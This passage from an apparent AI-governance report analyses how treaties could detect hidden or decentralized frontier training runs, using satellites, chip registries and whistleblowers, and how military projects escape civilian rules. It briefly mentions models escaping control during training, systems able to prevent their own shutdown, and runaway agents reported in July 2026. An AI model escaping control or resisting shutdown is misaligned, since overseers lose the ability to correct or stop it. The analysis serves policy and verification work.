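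A single site is very unlikely to hold all one million chips, since it would draw about a hundred times as much power as the smallest sites that satellites reliably find. But the figure isn't a strict limit, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and a government could take chips from a known owner for a secret project.

### What a hidden site could train

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. With the same assumptions as in earlier examples, including 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need

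5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about five months. The table gives the time for other sites and other runs, ending with all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate working together.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 5 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 6 months | 4 years |
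| 100,000 | 7 hours | 19 days | 5 months |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 3 days | 3 weeks |

A site just small enough to escape satellite detection could exceed the strictest treaty limit, 10^24 FLOP, in three days, but would need four years to repeat Grok 4's training run. A whole secret project would take longer, because it would also need chips for experiments before the final run.

The number of possible hidden attempts depends even more on how much computing a critical attempt takes. Suppose a million chips are missing and each project wants to finish its training run within six months. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 79,000 H100s, so the missing chips could supply at most 12 projects. They could supply about 95 if a run the size of GPT-5's were enough, and more than 6,000 if 10^24 FLOP were enough. Few groups have the skills or the money, so the real number would be far lower in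 every case. But a regime can't investigate thousands of possible projects individually, as it could with 12.

If a country consolidates without any international agreement, hidden sites add little to the foreign danger it already faces. The data center at Horinger, which is not secret, will soon have about 104,000 H100-equivalents, and China can train a large model there without anyone's permission. Hidden compute matters much more once a treaty has stopped the known projects, because secret projects could then be the main outside attempts left.

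### How better algorithms help a small site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as the MIRI treaty does. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

A site of 10,000 H100s would need four years to match Grok 4 with today's methods, 16 months with next year's, and about five months with those of the year after. It would finish soonest by waiting about 16 months and then training for 11, a total of a little over two years. The four years in the table therefore overstate the protection that detection gives.

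The computing that chips can do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. Satellites detect heat and buildings, so the detection limit could stay at about 10 megawatts while the amount of computing possible below it grew. A site would have to replace its chips to benefit, and a good tracking system could prevent that.

The leader also gains from better algorithms and would probably stay ahead of a small secret site. This lead helps a government that fears military defeat, but it helps much less against a loss of control, because a hidden model could reach the critical level even if a better one existed elsewhere.

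If a treaty stopped open research, a secret program would also have to discover new methods itself, because it could no longer read about other people's. It could still run the small experiments that the MIRI treaty wouldn't monitor. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, and testing at scale takes more chips, which makes the work easier to notice.

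### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs. Data centers are much more numerous, and more than 80% of the electricity they used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspectors who searched for data centers would waste most of their visits and repeatedly ask to enter sensitive government sites.

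A chip registry would record each chip when it left the factory and every time it changed hands. Inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none left. Future chips might also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since signals take longer to travel farther. These chips would need better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

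Koopmanschap and Barten point out that tracking stays nearly as effective when dangerous projects need fewer chips, because it follows each chip individually. If it worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips that were already missing when it began. Delay makes that search harder because more chips go missing in the meantime. Epoch AI's central estimates are that 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, so a registry that caught every shipment from January 2025 onward would have left inspectors about a quarter of the two-year total to find.

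The Megaspeed case both supports the idea of a registry and shows its weakness. Someone found the gap of 50,000 chips by comparing imports with a count of installed equipment, but neither that count nor the sales block showed where the chips had gone. Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to investigate too closely, and only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to The Business Times. Nvidia has promised stronger tracking, but a government that wanted to rely on a registry would probably need its own inspectors.

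Even a complete registry of chips wouldn't show what they were being used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat finding hidden data centers and checking for undeclared work at known ones as separate tasks. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing but can't reliably show the details of its work. They judge that states can't yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but might be able to after five years of serious effort.

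### Whistleblowers, researchers and money

A secret project also needs people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and nearly ready to use, but are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

An example with invented numbers shows how much loyalty matters. If 500 people know about a project and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 99%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, it falls to 39%, and with 100 people at that same rate it is about 10%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but people in the same project share the same fears and have passed the same loyalty screening, so their decisions aren't really independent.

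The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that the rate at which insiders expose a secret program can be very low. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned little about it until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about fifteen years after its founding. AI researchers may be harder to keep quiet, since many have worked abroad and could easily find other jobs.

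Scher suggests encouraging whistleblowers with money and protection. He would model the payments on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also extend offers of asylum to whistleblowers' families. Asylum would help most in countries that people can leave.

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if a group of well-known ones vanished from public work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States had a secret bomb program because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

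Inspectors could interview researchers who stayed in public view. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors a right to question staff, and it lets any member demand a short-notice inspection that the other side can't refuse. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so a treaty power that looks strong may do little in practice. Scher also recommends funding research on lie detection, but admits that scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

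Payments leave traces too. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost around $300 million and 100,000 about $3 billion. Agencies could look for purchases, rentals and hiring that don't fit a company's known business. Filings led reporters to the 400 servers, so this can work, but the companies involved had registered the equipment with China's central bank. A secret state program would have no reason to register its equipment, or to advertise for customers as chip dealers do. Even if authorities detect 25% of smuggling, they might detect a much smaller share of secret programs.

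Using several detection methods raises the chance of exposing a secret project. If satellites, whistleblowers and financial records each had a 50% chance of exposing it, and their failures were independent, the combined chance would be 88%. If the site were too small for satellites to detect, the chance would fall to 75%.

Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. A project that once needed 500 researchers might then need 50. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project within a year, the smaller staff would cut the chance of exposure in that year from 99% to 39%.

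## Training spread over many small sites

The estimates of what a hidden program could train assumed that all its chips were in one building. If a developer could connect many smaller sites over the internet, none would have to look like a large data center. Low-communication training makes this partly possible by letting distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging little data. So far, the largest well-documented run of this kind has used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

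### Why training chips usually sit together

When several groups of chips train one model, each group usually holds its own copy and works through different data. At each step, every group calculates a small adjustment to every weight. The groups then average these adjustments so that all the copies are identical before the next step.

Averaging billions of numbers after every training step requires very fast cables. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, each exchange of these numbers would take about eight days. DeepSeek's run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so a full run would take about 5,000 years.

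The groups also have to wait for the slowest one. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and each failure can stop the run.

### DiLoCo and its successor

Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, using its own share of the data.
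3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference, which sums up everything it changed.
4. The sites average these differences, use the result to update the shared model, and start the next round from there.

The researchers found that sites could take up to 500 training steps without communicating, with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, this would cut the 5,000 years of communication to about ten years. Rounding each number from 32 bits to four would cut it further, to a little over one year.

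The sites' copies of the model diverge while the sites work alone, which wastes some of the work. The waste grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data center to train an equally good model, but this estimate extrapolates a long way from a few small experiments.

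In the original DiLoCo, every site still had to wait for the others at the end of a round. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that removes this wait. A central program updates the shared model as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent their results, and a site that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, ordinary training spent 27% of the cluster's time on useful work, or 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The figure was 88% when the chips were split into eight independent groups.

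### Covenant-72B

The largest well-documented training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that anyone with enough chips could join without permission. Contributors earned rewards through a blockchain, and a program tested whether each contribution improved the model before accepting it.

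The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (two to process the token and four to work out the adjustments), so the run took about

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B would fall below the 10^24 FLOP threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training, but its developers would have had to report the run in advance and accept monitoring.

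Each contributor trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, or one in 64. Each change sent took 14 bits, two for its value and 12 for its position. Sending all 64 changes as ordinary 32-bit numbers would have taken 2,048 bits, so this method compressed the data just over 146 times. Contributors kept most of what they hadn't sent and added it to the next round's changes.

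Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. They also report download speeds of up to 500 megabits a second, but at that speed, downloading 19 compressed summaries of about two gigabytes each would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The real connections were probably several times faster.

Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly better on a broad knowledge test (67.1% against 65.6%) and worse on several common-sense tests. The two models' data and training recipes differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much performance was lost by spreading out the work, but it suggests the loss was modest.

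Contributors to the Bittensor network's training run were each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes them as anonymous people on home internet connections. At least 70 took part over the whole run, but no more than 20 contributed at a time. If each of those 20 had the minimum eight chips, the network had the power of about 360 H100s.

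A single site with 360 H100s would be far too small for satellites to find reliably, so splitting a run of this size across many sites does little to hide it from them. Splitting would matter more for runs that need tens of thousands of chips.

### Whether volunteer networks could catch up

By Epoch AI's estimate, the computing used in the largest decentralized runs has grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with about five times a year at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in

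ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which implies a starting gap closer to 2,000.

Decentralized runs would reach a fixed target much more easily than a moving one, which matters if a regime sets a threshold and leaves it there, or stops the frontier from advancing. The table starts from Covenant-72B in March 2026 and shows how long these runs would take to reach various sizes if they grew at Epoch AI's rate or at the slower rate of the frontier.

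| Size of run | At 20 times a year | At 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft's ban) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-5) | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |

The slower rate may be closer to the recent record. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in late 2024, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. About 15 months later, Covenant-72B used eight times as much, which is growth of roughly five times a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no sign that decentralized training is still gaining on the frontier.

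Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale and mainly doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips. It compares today's networks with two large precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money would buy enough AI chips for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons suggest that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

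Even a network of Bitcoin's size would fall far short of catching up with the frontier. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year for five years, they would reach about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, around 500 times what such a network could do. Growth may well slow before then, but if it continues at anything like its present pace, Epoch AI's conclusion that volunteers won't catch up this decade seems safe.

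Decentralized training could still matter even if it lags behind the frontier. In *Import AI 439*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls it a "political technology" because universities, governments and independent groups could pool their chips to build models that only a few companies can build now.

### Runs since March 2026

The later runs and plans are hard to compare, partly because their promoters tend to measure them by number of weights. 0G Labs (2026) disputed Covenant's claim to the record, saying it had trained a model with 107 billion weights with China Mobile in July 2025. But the computing a run takes also depends on how much text the model learns from. A model of that size trained on a hundredth of Covenant's tokens would take only about 1.5% as much computing as Covenant's run.

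Covenant's founder left the network in April 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to projects of this kind, the remaining participants restarted it from the public code and announced a plan to train a model with a trillion weights in May. Training an ordinary model of that size would take 14 times as much computing as Covenant-72B did, even with no more text.

In July, Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) described a smaller but more widely spread training run. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. This took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, one-eighteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Each computer held only part of the model, so none needed enough memory for all of it. For the same computing power, the network did 63% as much training as a data center with H100s would have.

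Volunteers can also improve a model that someone else has trained. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is having the model attempt problems, which separate computers can do with little communication. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve an open model from Alibaba. A network that starts from a strong open model could skip the part of training hardest to spread out. But Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project of this type in an ordinary data center, which suggests that spreading out the work is still a handicap for those who have a choice.

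### Companies that link their own data centers

Large companies are interested in low-communication training because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. A run that needs ten gigawatts could use ten sites of one gigawatt each.

Google has tested multi-site training on a small scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of two to five gigabits a second. In Google's tests, models trained with the method scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% with ordinary training. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. NVIDIA says it trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Both companies were reporting on their own technology.

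When a training run is spread over linked gigawatt sites, a regulator has to add up the computing used at all of them, because the total at any one site could look harmless. The sites themselves are still visible to satellites.

The main benefit for outside developers may be the ability to pool chips they already have. Google found that two generations of its chips, running at different speeds, could train one model together without loss of quality. A similar method could help Chinese companies combine their Nvidia and Huawei chips, though combining chips from two makers would probably be harder than combining two generations of Google's. It also wouldn't increase China's total supply of chips.

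### What would expose a secret network

Public networks are easy to find because they advertise for contributors and publish their models. Closing one might still be difficult. If a government ordered people in its own country to stop, participants elsewhere could carry on, as Covenant's participants did after its founder left.

A state would need a secret network mainly if a treaty stopped it from training openly. It could not recruit publicly. It would have to acquire all the chips itself, probably more than a single site would need for the same model, and keep every location hidden.

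The MIRI draft requires owners to register clusters above 16 H100s. Its definition of a cluster includes separate machines that work together over a network, but inspectors could have trouble proving that they do. In April 2026, MIRI announced in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that the registration requirement would also cover any cluster with more fast memory than 16 H100s have. Regulating memory is useful because chips must hold at least part of a model in memory while they train it. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and force the developer to use five times as many sites.

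These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried. MIRI announced them before its full research report, so they are best treated as provisional.

MIRI expects such a network to be exposed, largely because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each of them. If each of 20,000 sites had a one in 10,000 chance per year of attracting an inspector's attention or a whistleblower's report, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be 86%. Inspectors who found one site might find evidence linking it to others. Governments would also have tracked down most existing chips when the treaty began, leaving few for a secret network to use.

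The argument that a covert training network would be discovered is strongest when the network has very many tiny sites. A state that hid a few larger sites would have fewer people and buildings to keep secret, but each site would itself be an illegal cluster, and inspectors could look for it as they would for any single hidden data center.

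## Military and intelligence projects exempt from civilian rules

Most civilian AI rules exempt military and intelligence work. An army that trains a dangerous model may therefore not need to hide it from domestic authorities, unlike a secret training network, which has to hide because a law or treaty forbids it.

### What each rule leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Its wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers systems "with or without modification" regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as an army. But a company that sells one model to both the public and the army must still follow the Act, because the model's purpose isn't exclusively military.

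The EU AI Act's exemption grew during drafting. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), by the European civil society group ECNL, quotes a first draft that exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Drafters later added national security, which is harder to delimit. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that the final text conflicts with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security. A future court ruling could narrow the exemption.

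Article 3 of the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a human rights treaty, lets states exempt national security work from the treaty. The European Commission (2025) notes that such work must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defense altogether, without that condition. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes even the national security clause as a "blanket exemption".

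The main American rules for the government's own AI grant exemptions based on what a system does. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, which in American law roughly means a system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. The memo does cover the Pentagon's payroll software, which falls outside that definition. A companion memo exempts AI that agencies buy for national security systems, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies also leave these systems, and all AI within the intelligence community, out of the inventories they must compile under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), so outsiders can't count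 the exempt systems.

A footnote in the first memo may matter more for frontier training. It defines an agency to exclude government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do national defense research. The nuclear weapons laboratories are of this kind. They may not be fully exempt, since the memo covers AI that others develop on an agency's behalf.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, exempts the government less openly. It applies to any "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group, so a federal agency that trained its own model would not be a developer under the Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

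A defense contractor would still be a "person" under New York's law. If it lost control of a frontier model and someone was hurt, it would have to tell the state within 72 hours. It could remove passages from its published safety documents to protect national security, but would have to keep the originals for five years. California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

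China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. An organization that develops a model without offering it to the public falls outside them, so the army needs no special exemption.

Some of these rules also exclude research. The convention excludes systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The American memo excludes basic and applied research, unless it aims at a particular application for an agency. A critical attempt can fail during development, so these exclusions could matter as much as the military ones.

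### Using, modifying or training a model

A military that uses a civilian model as supplied doesn't create a new one. Its developer has already taken most of the risk of building the model, but connecting it to weapons or classified networks could make a failure worse.

Modifying a company's model is riskier than using it unchanged. Further training can weaken the model's safeguards, and the company may not be able to see what the model does on a classified network. The modified version is a risky deployment, but it adds less risk than a separate attempt to develop frontier AI because it shares most of its flaws with the original.

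A military that trains its own frontier model adds a full attempt. In the earlier example, consolidation cut the total risk from 39.7% to 26.0%. If the military responded by starting its own project, with the same 8% risk as the other outsiders, the total would rise to 31.9%, reversing more than 40% of that reduction. If it instead modified an existing model, adding a 2% risk, the total would rise only to 27.5%.

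The table shows roughly how the rules would apply in each case.

| Rule | Military uses a civilian model | Military modifies it | Military trains its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Company bound for the model it sells to the public; military use exempt | Exempt if the new version is only for military use | Exempt |
| US federal memo | Exempt within national security systems | Same | Same |
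| New York's RAISE Act | Company bound; federal agency not | Company bound if it does the work above the threshold; agency not | Contractor bound if it trains the model; agency not |
| China's interim measures | Company bound for its public service | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

### What is known about American projects

Most of the public evidence concerns the use of civilian models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for its staff that started with Google's Gemini.

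In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had modified for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. Anthropic says it tested them as it does its other models. The public doesn't know how much extra training they received or what the agencies have changed since.

The American military is not publicly known to have trained a frontier model of its own. The 2025 contracts look too small to fund one. At 2025 prices, $200 million would buy fewer than 7,000 H100s, which would take about six years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

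The government does own a much larger machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which it uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in the number format usually used for training. If it trained AI as efficiently as the clusters in the earlier examples, it could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about six weeks, or one the size of Grok 4's in 11 months. The government could try this without building a hidden facility, though a competitive model would also take skilled staff and many experiments. There is no public sign that anyone plans to do so.

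A dispute in early 2026 suggests why a military might want its own model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. If consolidation had left only one authorized company, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier and might have forced that company to cooperate or started its own project. A consolidation law with a military exemption could therefore lead the government that passed it to develop frontier AI outside the civilian rules.

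### What is known about Chinese projects

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 856 organizations involved in China's buildout of AI data centers. Strider is a private intelligence firm, and SCSP is an American nonprofit that wants the United States to stay competitive in AI. At least 88 of the 856, about one in ten, had ties to the army, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions, but the last category is broad enough to include companies that do no military work. The report also says that new data centers are serving military applications and that Chinese developers offer AI products for drones and command systems.

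These findings show that China's army has access to computing power and suppliers that would help with any of the three kinds of project, but not that it is training a frontier model. The central government had published no overall policy on AGI by mid-2025, though Strider and SCSP describe a state-linked institute in Beijing that is openly pursuing AGI.

The best-known Chinese case of modifying a model involved Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. In 2024 researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, described training a version of it on military dialogue. The resulting model was far from the frontier. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek, which is closer to using a model than modifying one. As with the American agencies, outsiders can't tell what either country does on classified computers.

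### Internal rules

Exempt projects still have to follow their own governments' rules. OMB points American agencies to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' principles of AI ethics, and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The Pentagon's ethical principles address the fear of losing control more directly by calling for the ability to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

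These rules would be a weak defense against a failed critical attempt. The directive concerns weapons, so it might not apply to a general model that escaped during training, and being able to switch off a deployed system helps only if the system can't prevent the shutdown. None of the three documents limits the size of a training run or requires an outside body's consent. However, a defense law passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including AGI, which could eventually recommend stronger rules.

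Less is known about China's internal rules. In a 2021 paper for a UN meeting on weapons, China called for human control over military AI, but its army has not published a review process comparable to the American one.

### The argument over exemption

Supporters of exemption argue that a civilian regulator is the wrong body to supervise an army. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the EU's reasons for its military exemption: the EU treaties leave national security to member states, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. A published safety report could also reveal a system's limitations to an enemy, and a regulator who ordered a shutdown in wartime could interfere with the chain of command.

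Internal review can work well. The US Navy runs its nuclear reactors without civilian licenses, under a specialized office with strict standards, and says it has never had a reactor accident. But American nuclear weapons plants also supervised themselves for decades, and the one at Hanford, Washington, left severe contamination that the government is still cleaning up.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee defense nuclear plants. Its experts work outside the Energy Department and can see classified information, but they can only make recommendations. A similar board for military AI would address much of the worry about secrecy. To stop a dangerous training run, it would need more power than the nuclear board has, and armed forces would probably resist granting it.

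ECNL (2023) opposed a blanket exemption in the Council of Europe's convention. It pointed out that human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for national security, as long as each restriction is clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate. Under that approach, a government would have to justify each exception. This is a good answer to the claim that security work can't function under general rules, but the approach was designed for harms to people's rights and offers little guidance on judging the risk of a training run.

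The lack of an outside check is more serious for loss of control than for most military risks. A bad weapon mostly endangers the people near it, but a failed critical attempt would endanger everyone, including people in countries with no say over the project. Secrecy could also leave other developers using a method they don't know is faulty. The public knows about the runaway OpenAI agents of July 2026 because companies disclosed what had happened. If a classified project had found the same fault first, its government might have kept it secret.

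Exemptions also set precedents. The standard nuclear inspection agreement lets countries without nuclear weapons remove nuclear material from monitoring to fuel submarines. When Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines, China objected that this would set a dangerous precedent. A country that exempted its army from a limit on AI training could expect its rivals to claim the same exemption, and would have trouble demanding inspections of their military data centers.

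### Proposals that would bind the military

The MIRI draft treaty covers armed forces. Each government would promise not to exceed the training limits itself and to stop everyone under its authority from doing so. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, and the draft's examples include medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, so neither could get one for its armed forces without the other's consent.

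Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, partly because some of their data centers do work unrelated to AI but have enough computing power to fall under the treaty. The draft provides for lighter inspections at sensitive sites, but inspectors would still have to verify what those data centers were doing. According to the draft's commentary, treating sites differently could weaken the treaty if members saw it as unfair.

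Consolidation proposals are less clear about whether military and intelligence projects would be exempt. Forethought's proposed international project would ban training runs outside it, and the ban would apply to its members' militaries unless the members wrote in an exception. A single national project that absorbed military work would still need someone outside the project to check it. The White House accord does not cover military or intelligence agencies because only companies signed it.

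The United States and China agreed on one limit for military AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement, which provides for no inspections, restricts only how a military uses AI, so either country could train a frontier model for its armed forces without violating it.

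## Whether rival states speed up when one country concentrates its effort

People who expect consolidation to backfire predict that a rival will make a critical attempt sooner, or with less care, than it would have otherwise. A rival that speeds up after a merger doesn't prove them right, because it might have sped up anyway. The size of the reaction also matters, since in the running example the consolidating country still benefits if it induces two attempts, but not if it induces three.

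No country has consolidated its frontier AI developers, so the evidence comes from the early years of the atomic bomb and from China's response to weaker American measures.

A rival state could speed up for at least four reasons. Its leaders might fear what the concentrated project would let its owner do. They might copy the project because they think it shows how to organize such work, which is partly why Forethought expects China to speed up. They might want the prestige of having the same technology. Or they might lose access to the leading country's technology and have to build their own.

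In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe a rival's AI can do, even if they are wrong. Sarah Kreps adds that the most dangerous time may be a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI. A merged project that worked in secret would make its progress harder for rivals to judge.

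### The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

Soviet physicists became interested in nuclear weapons without an American project to prompt them. By 1941 two of them had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). The German invasion interrupted their work, and in September 1942 Stalin approved a small project to find out whether a bomb was possible. By early 1945 the project probably employed no more than about 1,000 people, and that May its leaders requested only 400 more people for the main laboratory.

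They asked for so few even though Soviet leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them at Los Alamos, had reported the planned date of the first test. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarizes Holloway's research, says the leaders still felt no urgency. The secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources.

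The bombing of Hiroshima changed Soviet leaders' minds about the atomic bomb. Two weeks later, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put a committee under Beria in charge of all atomic work and told him to gather more intelligence on foreign bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, a third of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium.

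The Soviet Union therefore reacted strongly to the American bomb rather than to the project that built it. If China behaved the same way, a merger of American labs would matter less than a frightening display of what AI can do, which a private company could provide without any merger. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some people in China call Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding software security flaws, a "reverse DeepSeek".

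China may react faster than the comparison suggests. Its leaders are at peace and can read about American plans in the newspapers, while Soviet leaders were fighting for survival and distrusted their own spies.

Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs, because he feared an American monopoly. On this view, the American project brought the Soviet one forward by an unknown amount but didn't create the desire for it. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Soviet scientists could probably have finished their bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying saved two or three years. A more secure American project could have prevented that help, but the Soviet Union would still have had a reason to hurry.

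There is also some evidence that the Soviet program was careless. From 1949 the Mayak plutonium plant released radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villages downstream used for drinking water. But the American plant at Hanford also left severe contamination, so the need to catch up is at most part of the explanation.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain is the usual example of an ally that built its own weapon because the leading country shut it out. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with allies. In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers secretly approved work on atomic weapons, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

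Britain's earlier decisions fit the story less well. In September 1945, it began contingency plans for making plutonium, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The British Academy's *Chronology* shows that ministers authorized a reactor for this purpose that December, eight months before the McMahon Act. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history, the decision to build a bomb formalized what many people had assumed since August 1945.

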